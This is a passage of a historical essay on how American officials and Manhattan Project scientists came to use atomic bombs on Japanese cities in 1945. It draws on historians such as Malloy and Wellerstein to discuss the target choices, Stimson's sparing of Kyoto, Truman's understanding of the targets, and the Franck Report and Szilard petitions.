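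Bombs were going to be scarce partly because plutonium from the Hanford reactors could not be used in a gun-type bomb. In the spring and summer of 1944, physicists found that it would contain too much plutonium-240, an isotope that would make the bomb explode prematurely. In July project leaders gave up the plutonium gun and had to depend on implosion for plutonium bombs, which nobody had yet made to work. That December, Groves expected the first implosion bomb to yield only about 500 tons of TNT, compared with 10,000 for the uranium bomb (Anders, 1988, *The President and the Atomic Bomb*). In April 1945 he told Stimson to expect one uranium bomb around 1 August and a second before the end of the year. With so few bombs expected, planners had a strong reason not to risk one on a small target.

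Some people in Washington knew enough to see that the design choices were narrowing the options for using the bomb. Groves followed the design work, and Conant heard estimates of the likely damage when he visited Los Alamos in the summer of 1944. Neither man started a serious discussion of targets as a result. Malloy thinks Stimson and Marshall either missed the implications or assumed they could come back to the question. By December 1944 Parsons was asking only which city to bomb first. The Air Forces had taken no part in choosing a target, and did not start meeting Los Alamos staff about it until late January 1945.

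Malloy points out that the United States turned to deliberate area bombing only in late 1944 and early 1945, after Parsons had settled on his design. This timing counts against the common explanation that American leaders bombed Hiroshima because they had already accepted the killing of civilians when they burned Tokyo in March 1945. But the British had been bombing German cities since 1942, so the idea of targeting a city was hardly new to Parsons. Malloy also grants that the fire raids made officials more willing to accept what Los Alamos had prepared.

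### The objections of 1944

Some people at Los Alamos objected. On 18 May 1944, the day before Parsons sent Groves his plan, Parsons's deputy, Norman Ramsey, asked him whether the most effective use of the first bomb might be "a demonstration in more or less uninhabited territory". Ramsey raised the idea discreetly, as one of several matters for discussion, and framed it as a question about effectiveness.

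By September the idea of a demonstration had spread. Parsons told Groves on the 25th that "some tender souls are appalled" by the destruction the bomb might cause. He added that people in "high and responsible quarters" were proposing that, if the Allies were winning the war anyway, they explode the bomb in an American desert in front of foreign observers. Malloy could not identify these people. Five days later Bush and Conant suggested a demonstration to Stimson as part of a plan for international control, but he was not interested.

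Parsons thought a demonstration would be a "political and military fizzle". He argued that observers in a desert would see no human casualties and only a few sample buildings, whereas an explosion a thousand feet above Times Square would leave nobody in doubt. He had seen Port Chicago, the California naval yard where a cargo of munitions had blown up that July, and was sure that observers would find a desert explosion disappointing, even its crater.

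Oppenheimer supported him in a letter to Groves on 6 October, agreeing completely that it was a fallacy to treat a controlled test as the culmination of the laboratory's work. Malloy counts this as strong support for using the bomb on Japanese cities, but in the sentence he quotes, Oppenheimer rejects stopping at a test without saying what the bomb should be used on.

The objectors had little chance of persuading anyone who could decide how the bomb would be used. Ramsey took his question to the man designing the weapon, and Groves heard about the "tender souls" in a letter from Parsons that argued against them. Groves later wrote that the first serious suggestion of not using the bomb came after Germany's surrender, when Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, asked him whether the surrender changed the plans for Japan. But Parsons had told him seven months earlier that responsible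 people wanted to use the bomb only in a demonstration. Groves may have forgotten the letter, or may not have considered the proposal serious. Either way, when he complained that the objectors spoke up only after Germany's defeat, he left out a discussion he had been told about.

### How the government became committed

Groves wrote that the United States at first had no commitment to use atomic weapons against anyone, but that as the project took more money and effort, "the government became increasingly committed to the ultimate use of the bomb". He also wrote that the original decision to go all out was based on using the bomb to end the war, which partly conflicts with his first claim. If leaders meant to use the bomb from the start, the spending did not create that intention, though it may have made it harder to give up.

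The commitment was large. In under three years Groves built an industry that Anders describes as bigger and more complicated than any single private industrial complex of the period, and he skipped the usual pilot plants to save time. Makhijani notes that the project sometimes used more of the top priority ratings for scarce materials than all other Army and civilian programmes combined. By April 1945 the Air Forces had organised, trained and equipped a special bomber group to drop the bomb.

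The wait for Roosevelt's approval did not delay work on the bomb. Groves wrote a progress report in August 1944 saying that Los Alamos would probably need to test the implosion bomb, but Roosevelt did not see it until 30 December. He approved it then, along with a newer report, in a meeting of about half an hour. Stimson had asked for the meeting mainly because Britain seemed to have passed atomic information to France. Anders writes that by late 1944 the project had "tremendous bureaucratic momentum".

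At about the same time, the project lost its original justification. Alsos, an American intelligence mission that followed the Allied armies into Europe, found that Germany had made almost no progress towards a bomb. Makhijani says this finding made no difference to the American effort, and takes that as evidence of momentum. But the effort would likely also have continued if Groves was right that the leaders' purpose had always been to end the war.

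"Momentum" can mean at least three things here, and an objector would have had to answer each of them differently.

One is the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing with something because of money already spent. Someone who reasons this way would use the bomb because it had cost $2 billion, even if using it did more harm than good. There is little direct evidence that any top official thought like this. Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility* quotes a line about Groves's briefing of Truman on 25 April 1945, which says that the new President "did not show any concern over the amount of funds being spent". Wellerstein adds that Groves was obviously relieved. The money may still have influenced Truman, but one would expect a man trying to justify the spending to show some concern about it.

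The low remaining cost of using the bomb, unlike the money already spent, was a valid reason to use it. Ord puts the bomb's cost at nine days of war spending, so in 1942, on money alone, it was worth building only if it promised to shorten the war by more than that. By the summer of 1945 almost all of the money had been spent and the crews were trained, so even a small chance of ending the war a day sooner would justify the remaining expense. An official who ignored sunk costs would therefore have found the case for using the bomb stronger than before. The objectors had to convince officials that the harms, civilian deaths and a possible arms race, outweighed the benefit of an earlier peace.

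Officials also feared being blamed for wasted money if the project failed. In March 1944 Truman, then a senator investigating waste in the war effort, was refused permission to look into the project and wrote to Stimson that responsibility for any waste "rests squarely on the War Department". Jack Madigan, a War Department official, joked that if the project succeeded Congress would not investigate it, and if it failed Congress would investigate nothing else. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the Office of War Mobilization, warned Roosevelt that a failed project would face "relentless investigation and criticism". Byrnes was still worried about showing results for the money when Szilard visited him in May.

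Madigan and Byrnes were worried about a bomb that did not work, and a successful test in the desert would have partly eased that worry. Fear of blame for having a working bomb and not using it is harder to document. The best evidence is Groves's note of March 1945 about the reputations at stake. An official could rationally have this fear even if using the bomb was wrong for the country, because Congress or the public might ask what the $2 billion was for, or why soldiers died while the bomb sat in storage. The scientists could not protect officials from those questions because they had no political standing of their own, and secrecy kept them from building support in Congress or the press for holding the bomb back.

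### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Even if persuasion was unlikely to work, a scientist could refuse to continue working on the bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team, is usually described as the only scientist who left Los Alamos on moral grounds.

*Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article Rotblat published in 1985, says he joined the bomb project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. In March 1944, when he was living with James Chadwick, the head of the British team, Groves came to dinner and remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, since thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany. Niels Bohr also told him he expected an arms race after the war. Late in 1944 Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up their bomb project, and he asked to leave.

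Security officials then showed Chadwick a thick file of allegations that Rotblat was a spy who planned to fly to England and parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could disprove many of the details, and the intelligence chief admitted the file was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. The New York Review of Books reported in 2005 that officials had threatened to arrest him if he did. As a cover story, he and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland, which was also true. His colleagues gave him a farewell party, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

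His departure had no visible effect on the project. He was measuring the gamma rays that accompany fission, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989. His work was useful, but the bomb did not depend on him, and by December 1944 the main obstacles were in explosives engineering, which was not his field. He left alone and could not give his reason, so his colleagues had no example to follow and officials did not have to answer a protest.

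Rotblat may not have left entirely by choice. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, reports an argument by Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the British partly pushed him out. Groves was angry that French scientists in the British programme wanted to go home, where they might talk to Joliot-Curie, by then a known Communist. Chadwick could ease the dispute by removing non-British members from his team, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. In a comment on the same post, Norris points out that Rotblat stayed for about eight months after the dinner with Groves. Rotblat himself said he decided to leave because of the news about Germany. If Brown is right, Chadwick had his own reasons to let Rotblat go, and the resignation put even less pressure on the project.

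Rotblat's case shows that one replaceable person could not change the outcome by leaving quietly and late. It is much weaker evidence of what a large group could have done in 1943, or of what would have happened if Oppenheimer had resigned. But Rotblat's account of why others stayed suggests that a large group would have been hard to assemble. The most common reason he heard was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some colleagues thought it would save American lives, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat was describing only the scientists with a social conscience, whom he considered a minority. He wrote that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

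### Did the engineers have more influence than the objectors?

Oppenheimer's recommendation of December 1943 helped determine what kind of bomb the United States had in August 1945. Nothing that Ramsey, the "tender souls" or Rotblat did in 1944 changed the weapon or the plans for it. On this evidence, a few scientists affected the bomb's use more through engineering decisions than any did by protesting. That effect may still have been small, though, and there are several reasons not to make too much of the comparison.

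Parsons, the person most responsible for the design, was a naval officer. The scientists were responsible mainly for Oppenheimer's decision about priorities and for calculations by him, Bethe, von Neumann and later Penney. Malloy finds no conspiracy to steer the choice of target, and says that neither Parsons nor the scientists set out to shape it. By September 1944 Parsons was openly arguing for a city as the target, but the design already favoured one.

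The design also left important choices open. The same bomb could have exploded over a desert, or over an arsenal after a warning to the people nearby. Stimson was still able to keep Kyoto off the target list. Even if Los Alamos had also finished an underwater bomb, officials could have chosen to drop the air-burst bomb on a city. But the engineers had made some uses easier than others, and in 1945 the easiest was the one they had already prepared for, though people in Washington had paid little attention to the design until then.

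How much freedom Oppenheimer had is hardest to judge. If any competent director under the same pressure for speed would have dropped the underwater bomb, he was only passing on a preference from above. Parsons's resistance suggests that there was some room to decide otherwise, since he and his group leaders believed they could continue the underwater work without delaying anything else. But Parsons lost the argument to Oppenheimer, who wanted fewer designs and a quicker result. A scientist who hoped to keep the bomb away from cities by preserving the underwater design would have had to argue for a slower and more difficult weapon while the project's leaders still feared that Germany would build a bomb first.

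## April to July 1945: how officials settled on using the bomb

Truman received his first full briefing on the bomb on 25 April 1945, 13 days after he became President. Groves and Stimson spent at most 45 minutes with him, according to notes that the historian Alex Wellerstein has published alongside the documents. Groves had written a 23-page report on the project, from raw materials to the plans for using the weapon. He recalled years later that Truman kept interrupting and complained that he did not like reading papers. Stimson brought a three-page memorandum in which he warned that the bomb might destroy modern civilization if nobody controlled it, and that the American monopoly would not last.

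So Truman did hear about the long-term danger that worried Szilard from Stimson, his own Secretary of War. But Stimson did not connect that danger with how the United States would use its first bombs. Malloy notes that nobody at the briefing raised the choice of targets or the possibility of a demonstration. The Target Committee met for the first time two days later.

### The Target Committee picks cities

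The committee met at the Pentagon on 27 April, and Groves's deputy, General Thomas Farrell, presided for most of the day. Its members wanted large urban areas at least three miles across, which the crew could find by eye rather than by radar. They also needed a city that was not already destroyed, but the minutes, which Wellerstein quotes in an essay on Kyoto, record that the Air Forces were "systematically bombing out" Japan's cities and would probably not hold any back for the project. Tokyo was already "practically rubble". Of the 17 places the committee listed for study, Hiroshima was the largest untouched target that the bombers had not given priority.

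Scientists dominated the second meeting, held on 10 and 11 May in Oppenheimer's office at Los Alamos. They ranked Kyoto first, followed by Hiroshima, Yokohama, Kokura and Niigata. Kyoto had more than a million people, several war factories and many wooden houses. The committee also thought that Kyoto's people, being "more highly intelligent", would better understand what the weapon meant. It rejected any small, isolated military target because a bomb that missed would be wasted.

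On 28 May the committee chose Kyoto, Hiroshima and Niigata. It left the aiming points to the crews, but wanted the first bomb dropped in the centre of the chosen city. It told planners to disregard the industrial areas, which were small and scattered around the edges of the three cities.

Malloy points out that Parsons had reasoned the same way a year earlier. Several of the same people were involved, including von Neumann, Penney and Ramsey, who all sat on the committee. Ramsey had raised the idea of a demonstration in 1944 and now helped write the summary that put Kyoto at the top of the list.

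Up to that point, these scientists had more say over the targets than almost any official in Washington. But the committee's job was only to work out where the bomb would do the most damage and make the strongest impression. The job did not include considering whether to use it on a city at all, and anyone who raised that question would have been asking colleagues to give up the assignment.

### Marshall and Stimson object

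In the same weeks, two of the most senior men above Groves had different ideas. On 16 May Stimson told Truman that he wanted to hold the Air Forces to precision bombing in Japan, and that the same rule of sparing civilians should apply "as far as possible" to new weapons. On 25 May one of his aides drafted a public statement promising a military target, if possible a naval base.

On 29 May Marshall told Stimson that the United States might first use the bomb on "straight military objectives such as a large naval installation". If that did not bring a result, he thought it should name several large manufacturing areas and warn the people to leave before destroying any of them. He worried that careless use might bring condemnation. Marshall was not opposed to destroying cities, and Malloy finds no sign that the ordinary bombing of Japan troubled him as it troubled Stimson. But Marshall, the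 Army's most senior officer, had suggested a military target and a warning two weeks before the Franck Report argued against a surprise attack.

According to Malloy, neither man yet knew what the Target Committee had agreed. They found out the next morning, when Stimson called Groves to his office. Groves recalled that Stimson called himself "the kingpin" in the matter and said bluntly that he did not want Kyoto bombed. Groves later described Kyoto as the only issue, but he wrote in a note that day that Stimson and Marshall "did not approve the three targets we had selected, particularly Kyoto". General Arnold wrote in his diary only that the targets had been disapproved. Malloy infers that the two men objected to the whole approach. If so, they soon dropped the objection, since Hiroshima and Niigata were still on the list that Groves showed Marshall on 13 June.

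### Conant's war plant

The Interim Committee took up the matter on 31 May. Its eight members met with Marshall, Groves and the four physicists of the Scientific Panel, and spent most of the morning discussing relations with the Soviet Union. Over lunch, some of them talked about demonstrating the bomb. In August, Lawrence wrote that Oppenheimer and Groves had both said the only way to demonstrate it was to attack a real target full of buildings.

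Marshall left at lunchtime for other business. In the afternoon Stimson said that they could not concentrate on a civilian area, but should make a "profound psychological impression" on as many inhabitants as possible. To meet both aims, Conant suggested that the best target would be a vital war plant with many workers, "closely surrounded by workers' houses", and Stimson agreed.

The formula described the factory as the target and the houses only as its surroundings, so people who disliked bombing civilians could accept an attack that would kill a great many of them. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Bernstein calls the formula an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing.

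It also contradicted the Target Committee's decision, three days earlier, to ignore factories and aim for the middle of a city. Groves was in the room, and Malloy finds no evidence that he corrected Conant or Stimson, then or later. But the minutes are so brief that they could have left a correction out. The Hiroshima crew chose a bridge in the city centre as their aiming point because its T shape was easy to recognise, and the major war plants on the outskirts were largely undamaged.

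Even Robert Newman, a historian who strongly defends the bombing, concedes that the meeting that afternoon could have ended differently if Marshall had stayed. But Stimson, who chaired it, shared many of Marshall's doubts and still accepted the compromise. Malloy thinks the weapon limited Stimson most, since Los Alamos had built a bomb suited to cities, and Groves, Oppenheimer and the Target Committee all wanted to use it on a city.

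### Would access have been enough?

The Met Lab's objectors believed that officials would decide differently if they heard the right arguments. The Scientific Panel is one test of that belief, because its four members had the access to officials that the objectors lacked. In their report of 16 June, they endorsed military use.

The report made the Panel look more united than it was. Oppenheimer, who wrote it, admitted in it that the Panel's scientific colleagues were not unanimous. According to Malloy, the Panel was also badly divided over whether military use was necessary and what "military use" meant, and Lawrence apparently argued for a demonstration. But officials received a single recommendation, which matched what the Interim Committee had already decided. On 21 June the committee confirmed its earlier advice, calling for the kind of target Conant had described, a "dual target" (Teaching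 American History, *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*).

The Panel had more success with its advice that the government tell its main allies about the bomb before using it, as a first step towards cooperation. Many scientists who disagreed about the bombing agreed on this. On 21 June the committee recommended that Truman tell Stalin about the project at the coming conference of Allied leaders, which would require little of the government and delay nothing. At the same meeting it recommended cancelling Britain's veto under the Quebec Agreement, so although it was willing to inform allies, it did not want to need their consent.

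The Panel's example does not show that access was worthless, because officials had chosen its four members, all of whom had led major parts of the project. If Franck or Szilard had been a member, the Panel would probably have sent Stimson a split report. Ralph Bard's case suggests what might have happened to the minority view.

Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy and a full member of the Interim Committee, wrote a memorandum on 27 June proposing that Japan receive a "preliminary warning", so that the United States could keep its standing as a great humanitarian nation. George Harrison, Stimson's assistant, passed it to Stimson the next day, and the plan did not change. Gar Alperovitz cites evidence that Bard also put the idea to Truman, who replied that he had already examined the question of a warning thoroughly. But Bernstein points out, as the National Security Archive notes, that Bard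 later denied such a meeting and that the White House appointment logs support him. Bard's case therefore does not prove that the President heard the objection and rejected it.

Bard had only one of the committee's eight votes, and he wrote his memorandum after the committee had made and confirmed its recommendation. He also served in the Navy Department, while the Army ran the project and Stimson had to approve the target list. His rank guaranteed that someone would read the memorandum, which the Met Lab scientists could not count on, but it did not let him delay anything.

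### How Stimson kept Kyoto off the list

Stimson did have that power, and he used it repeatedly. On 1 June he asked Arnold why the Air Forces were burning Tokyo after he had been promised precision bombing. Arnold explained that Japanese industry was scattered among workers' homes. Stimson seems to have accepted this, but told him there was one city the Air Forces must not bomb without his permission.

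Groves kept trying to get Kyoto back on the target list. On 21 July, when Stimson was with Truman at the Potsdam conference outside Berlin, Harrison cabled Stimson at Groves's urging to ask that Kyoto be the first-choice target. Stimson refused the same day. On 24 July, as a precaution, he went over his reasons with Truman again. He said that bombing Kyoto would be a "wanton act" that might leave the Japanese too bitter to side with the United States against the Soviet Union after the war, and Truman agreed emphatically.

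Historians disagree about Stimson's motives for sparing Kyoto. He told Groves that it was Japan's old capital and a centre of its culture, and he may also have been easing his conscience about the rest of the bombing. *Henry Stimson didn't go to Kyoto on his honeymoon* (Wellerstein, 2023) rejects the popular story that he had spent his honeymoon there.

Stimson's removal of Kyoto from the target list is the clearest case of a civilian overruling the planners. He succeeded partly because he had the authority, and partly because he asked for something definite. Anyone could check whether Kyoto was on the list, whereas nobody checked whether the crews had instructions to "concentrate on a civilian area". His demand also did not threaten the operation, because another city could take Kyoto's place, and Groves added Nagasaki when he finally gave in.

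At Potsdam, Stimson proposed telling the Japanese, before using the bomb, that they could keep their Emperor, which might have made surrender easier. Truman and James Byrnes, by then Secretary of State, turned him down.

Marshall also got part of what he wanted. When Groves showed him three possible targets on 13 June, he preferred Kokura, which had a huge arsenal with 36 major buildings. Malloy presumes that this is why Kokura was in the final order. It was the primary target on 9 August, with an aiming point inside the arsenal, but smoke hid the arsenal and the crew flew on to Nagasaki. The planned aiming point there was in a residential district, but the bombardier picked a new one because of a gap in the clouds, and the bomb fell on an industrial valley several miles to the north. Malloy attributes Nagasaki's lower death toll, about half of Hiroshima's, to this accident and to the surrounding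 hills.

### The order of 25 July

At Potsdam, Stimson was still worried about the targets. On 22, 23 and 24 July he asked Arnold where the bomb would fall and what it would do, including to women and children. On the third day Arnold told him that he would have to wait for the results of consultations in Washington. Arnold's aide had gone there to consult people including Groves, whose plans had prompted Stimson's questions.

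Officials wrote an order because the Air Forces wanted one. According to the National Security Archive, the Air Forces' senior commanders apparently did not want to be responsible for the first atomic attack on a city without formal authority. Groves drafted the order on 24 July, and Stimson and Marshall approved it the next day. It left the timing of the first attack to commanders in the Pacific and told them to drop further bombs as soon as the project's staff had them ready, so nobody in Washington had to decide on a second attack.

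On 31 July General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the strategic air forces in the Pacific, reported that every target city except Hiroshima was thought to have prisoner-of-war camps, and asked what to do. Officials debated whether to consult Stimson. Groves decided the matter himself and told Spaatz that the targets were unchanged, though he could start with Hiroshima.

### Did civilians defer to the military?

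One explanation for this is that civilian officials deferred to soldiers. But deference covers several kinds of behaviour, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

The civilian leaders left the planning to others, but this was normal. Truman took no part in the Target Committee's work, and Stimson approved Groves's draft within a day. *Truman Wasn't the Decider* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2025) points out that presidents did not choose military targets. Marshall, a soldier, delegated as much as Stimson did.

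Officials also accepted the description of mostly civilian targets as military. The information sheets available at Potsdam emphasized each city's war industries, and Malloy thinks Stimson and Truman deceived themselves with the help of such material. The description they relied on most came from Conant, a civilian, and soldiers did not force it on the committee. It gave uneasy civilians a reason to agree to something they found hard to refuse.

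On the surviving evidence, Truman asked very few questions, and it is fair to fault him for that. Stimson asked a great many, but he apparently never found out where in the city the crew would aim. If he had, he would have known that the crews were not going to follow Conant's formula.

The pressure to use the bomb on a city came mostly from inside the Manhattan Project, from officers such as Groves and Parsons and scientists such as Oppenheimer, so the disagreement was not between soldiers and civilians. Marshall had more doubts about bombing a city than Oppenheimer did. Arnold later said that at Potsdam he had suggested a harbour as the target, and Spaatz wrote in his diary on 11 August that he had not favoured the bomb when he first heard about it. Their accounts support the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence than Marshall's remarks, which an official noted down in May, because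 both men were describing their views after Hiroshima.

Senior military and civilian officials deferred to the people who had built the weapon and knew most about it. This made things harder for the objectors in Chicago, who were challenging their own profession's most trusted representatives as well as the Army. They also had a possible ally in Marshall on whether to give a warning, but secrecy kept them from knowing it.

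### How much did Truman decide?

For decades most people understood the bombing as a deliberate choice by the President. This view came mainly from Stimson's article "The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb", published in *Harper's Magazine* in February 1947. McGeorge Bundy, later a presidential adviser, assembled it from drafts by several people who had worked on atomic policy. According to the article, American leaders had always regarded the bomb as a legitimate weapon, and used it on a populated place to shock Japan into surrendering. Truman encouraged the same impression in a speech he wrote for a journalists' dinner in December 1945, saying that he and Stimson had weighed the decision "most prayerfully", but that the President had to decide. Both men were answering for their own actions, and Stimson was responding to public criticism.

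Groves described Truman's part as "noninterference". In *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), Wellerstein argues that Truman did not understand the plans he was leaving alone. According to Wellerstein's summary of the book, *What You May Not Know About Truman*, Truman probably thought that Hiroshima was a military base and did not know that a second bomb would follow within days. In Wellerstein's account, the mistake about Hiroshima began when Stimson stressed how civilian Kyoto was compared with the other targets, and Truman took this to mean that the others were not civilian at all.

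The best evidence that Truman did not expect the bomb to be used on civilians is his diary for 25 July. He wrote that he had told Stimson to use it on "military objectives and soldiers and sailors", not women and children, and that the target would be "a purely military one". He had no obvious reason to mislead anyone in a private diary. Stimson also never recorded, in his notes on their meetings, telling Truman that civilians would be killed, and a sample announcement that Truman received referred to a "Nagasaki Naval Base". A cable that Stimson showed him on 24 July left out the uranium bomb and gave dates only for bombs of the type tested in New Mexico, one on about 6 August and the next on about 24 August. Truman could easily have expected a single attack followed by a long gap. Most historians assume that he saw the final order, but in *Alex Wellerstein on the craft of nuclear history*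 (Thomas 2026), Wellerstein says he knows of no evidence from the time that Truman did.

On this account, Truman learned the truth on 8 August, when Stimson showed him photographs of Hiroshima. By then the attack on Nagasaki was about to begin. On 10 August Groves reported that another bomb would soon be ready, and Marshall wrote on the report that the bomb was not to be dropped on Japan "without express authority from the President". That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered a stop to the atomic bombing. He said that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible, and that he did not like killing "all those kids". Wellerstein considers the order to stop Truman's first truly informed major decision about the bomb.

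The diary can be read in other ways. Malloy takes it as a sign that Truman was troubled about civilians but let the pressure of events override his concern. Bernstein and Richard Frank have suggested that he either did not grasp the weapon's power or was fooling himself. Hiroshima was also partly a military target, with an army depot and about 31,000 troops, according to a Los Alamos historian quoted by Stars and Stripes, so Truman might have called it military even if he knew it was a city.

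A conversation on 6 June is harder to fit with Wellerstein's view. Stimson told Truman he feared that the Air Forces would bomb Japan so thoroughly that the new weapon would lack "a fair background to show its strength". Truman laughed and said he understood. Stimson's remark makes little sense unless the bomb was meant for a built-up area, although Truman may not have thought it through. Truman also publicly called Hiroshima "a military base" on 9 August, a day after he had supposedly learned otherwise. Wellerstein might answer that Truman did not write many of his own public statements, a caution Wellerstein gives in his earlier essay on Kyoto.

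The reason for the halt is also uncertain. Japan's offer to surrender if the Emperor kept his throne reached Washington the same day. Malloy thinks both the offer and the civilian deaths influenced Truman.

Wellerstein's account has persuaded most reviewers. Ross, in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, calls the book's treatment of the bombing rigorous but finds the chapters on 1945 to 1950 thinner. Lauder, in *The Burden of the Bomb*, complains that it overlooks a well-known article by the political scientist Warner Schilling on how presidents "decide without actually choosing". Lauder thinks that phrase describes Truman's assent to the target list very well. According to Shepherd Express' *Truman and the Bomb*, a rival book by D. M. Giangreco argues that Truman knew more about the project before he became President than he admitted. Even if that is right, it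 does not show that he knew where the bombs would fall. Wellerstein presents his account as an interpretation, not as definitive.

The disagreement matters for judging what the scientists could have achieved. If Stimson's article is accurate, the President had considered the question and disagreed with them. If Wellerstein is right, Truman had a veto but lacked one fact that anyone who knew the plan could have told him in a sentence. The scientists on the Target Committee knew it, but they had recommended the cities themselves. The objectors at the Met Lab would gladly have told him, but they had not seen the target list and could not get an appointment with him.

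The order of 10 August shows how quickly a President could stop the bombing once he chose to. But Truman might not have called it off in July even if someone had told him the truth about Hiroshima, because he was still expecting to invade Japan. By 10 August Japan was offering to surrender, and he could wait.

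## May to August 1945: the scientists' objections and where they went

Between March and July 1945, scientists who feared a surprise attack on Japan sent several messages towards the White House. There is no known evidence that Truman read any of the messages in the table below, and it is uncertain whether Stimson did. Gest, in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, and Kirstein, in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, worked out the Szilard petition's route from a War Department file. Gest had signed one of the petitions as a young member of the chemistry division at Oak Ridge.

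| Message | Date | Who held it | How far it got | Already decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's letter asking Roosevelt to see Szilard, who had written a memorandum on international control | March 1945 | The White House | Roosevelt died with the letter unopened | The Air Forces had formed a special bomber group |
| A memorandum by Szilard | May | Byrnes | Byrnes refused to pass it on | The Target Committee had ranked cities |
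| The Franck Report | 11 June | Franck, Compton, then Harrison, Stimson's assistant | Harrison described it to Stimson on 26 June | The Interim Committee had recommended use without warning on 1 June, and confirmed this on 21 June |
| Szilard's first petition | 3 July | Scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge, and Teller at Los Alamos | Szilard replaced it, but Compton almost certainly sent a copy to Washington | The same |
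| Petitions from Oak Ridge | July | The laboratory's director, Colonel Kenneth Nichols, then Groves | Stimson's office, 1 August | Stimson and Marshall had issued the attack order on 25 July |
| Szilard's final petition | 17 July | Compton (19 July), Nichols (24 July), Groves (25 July) | Stimson's office, 1 August | The same, and the Allies had published surrender terms on 26 July |

Szilard dated his final petition July 17, eight days before the attack order. It reached Stimson's office a week after the order and five days before the bombing of Hiroshima.

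### Szilard meets Byrnes

In a March 1945 memorandum, Szilard argued that the United States was so exposed to atomic attack that it had to seek international control. After Roosevelt's death he tried to see Truman, but a White House aide sent him to James Byrnes, according to the Department of Energy. Byrnes, whom Truman was about to make Secretary of State, refused to share Szilard's arguments with the President, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

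Byrnes was also Truman's representative on the Interim Committee, so Szilard had put his case to one of its members before it recommended using the bomb. The scientists' later messages came after that recommendation.

Szilard had once argued for using the bomb. In January 1944 he wrote to Bush to urge faster work, saying that unless the United States used atomic weapons in the current war, the public would not understand their power and would not make the sacrifices needed for peace. Compton made a similar argument against the Franck Report in June 1945, and Teller made it to Szilard in July. Officials who wanted to use the bomb could therefore answer the objectors with other scientists' arguments, including one that Szilard himself had made.

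### The Franck Report

James Franck, a German refugee who had won the Nobel Prize in physics, formed his committee at the Met Lab on 4 June. It had seven members, including Szilard and Seaborg, and finished its report within a week. Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of the report but credited Franck and Szilard with its emphasis on not using the bomb against Japan.

In *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) started from the danger to American cities. They expected secrecy to protect the American lead for only a few years, because physicists everywhere knew the basic facts. The United States could not monopolize the world's uranium either, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and very probably had some. A larger stockpile would not make the country safe, because a weaker enemy would be tempted to strike first. The remaining protections were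 an international agreement or scattering the population and industry of the big cities.

An agreement would depend on trust. If the United States secretly built such an indiscriminate weapon and suddenly released it, other countries would hardly believe that it wanted the weapon abolished. The committee therefore proposed a demonstration before representatives of all the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island.

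If an agreement looked unlikely, however, the committee preferred to keep the bomb secret. It expected the arms race to begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration, and thought the United States needed five or six more years to build a substantial stockpile. An official who accepted this reasoning still had to judge what the Soviet Union would agree to before choosing between a demonstration and secrecy.

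The committee offered much less on how to end the war. It doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's resistance, because ordinary raids had already burned the largest cities. It proposed the demonstration mainly to win the trust of other countries, and did not claim that a demonstration would make Japan surrender. To address the fear of having wasted public money, it argued that Americans would understand keeping a weapon for extreme emergencies, since they had paid for large stores of poison gas and did not want to use them.

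The Franck Committee discussed an attack without warning as "one possible way" of revealing the bomb, which suggests that its members did not know the Interim Committee had already recommended such an attack. However, the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) states that Compton had reported the recommendation to the Met Lab.

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. One of Stimson's aides told him, untruthfully, that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with an assistant. In a covering note, Compton complained that the committee had ignored the many lives the bomb would probably save, and said that without its use in this war the world would have no adequate warning about the next one. Anyone in Stimson's office who opened the report would first have read a criticism of it by a member of the Scientific Panel.

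Harrison mentioned the report to Stimson in a memorandum on 26 June, five days after the Interim Committee had confirmed its advice. According to Kirstein, he wrongly described it as rejecting any use of the bomb at that time. Rabinowitch later recalled feeling that "a kind of soundproof wall" surrounded the scientists, who could write to Washington or go there and talk to somebody but never got a reaction.

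### What the petitions asked for

By July Szilard had little hope of changing the outcome. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, Szilard (1945) told colleagues that however small the chance of influencing events, a large number of scientists ought to go on record against the bomb on moral grounds. He pointed out that many of them blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against their country's crimes, even though Germans who protested had risked their lives and the scientists risked only the displeasure of the people in charge.

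Szilard's first version of the petition, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard 1945), described atomic bombs as primarily a means for the "ruthless annihilation of cities" and compared the American raids on Japan with the German raids on England that Americans had condemned. After 59 people signed it, Szilard rewrote it in milder terms to win more support, and left out both passages. Seventy people at the Met Lab, including Szilard, signed the result, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard 1945). Many accounts give the number as 67, the figure Szilard used at the time.

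Kirstein points out that neither the Franck committee nor the petitioners opposed the bomb unconditionally. The committee was willing to accept its use on Japan after a demonstration, and perhaps an ultimatum, if the United Nations and the American public approved. The petitioners asked Truman not to use it unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, they wanted him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

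Kirstein concludes that the dissenters only modestly questioned official policy. This fits the petition better than the Franck Report, whose conditions in practice ruled out an attack in early August. To get the consent of the United Nations and the public, as the report required, the government would have had to reveal the bomb and then wait.

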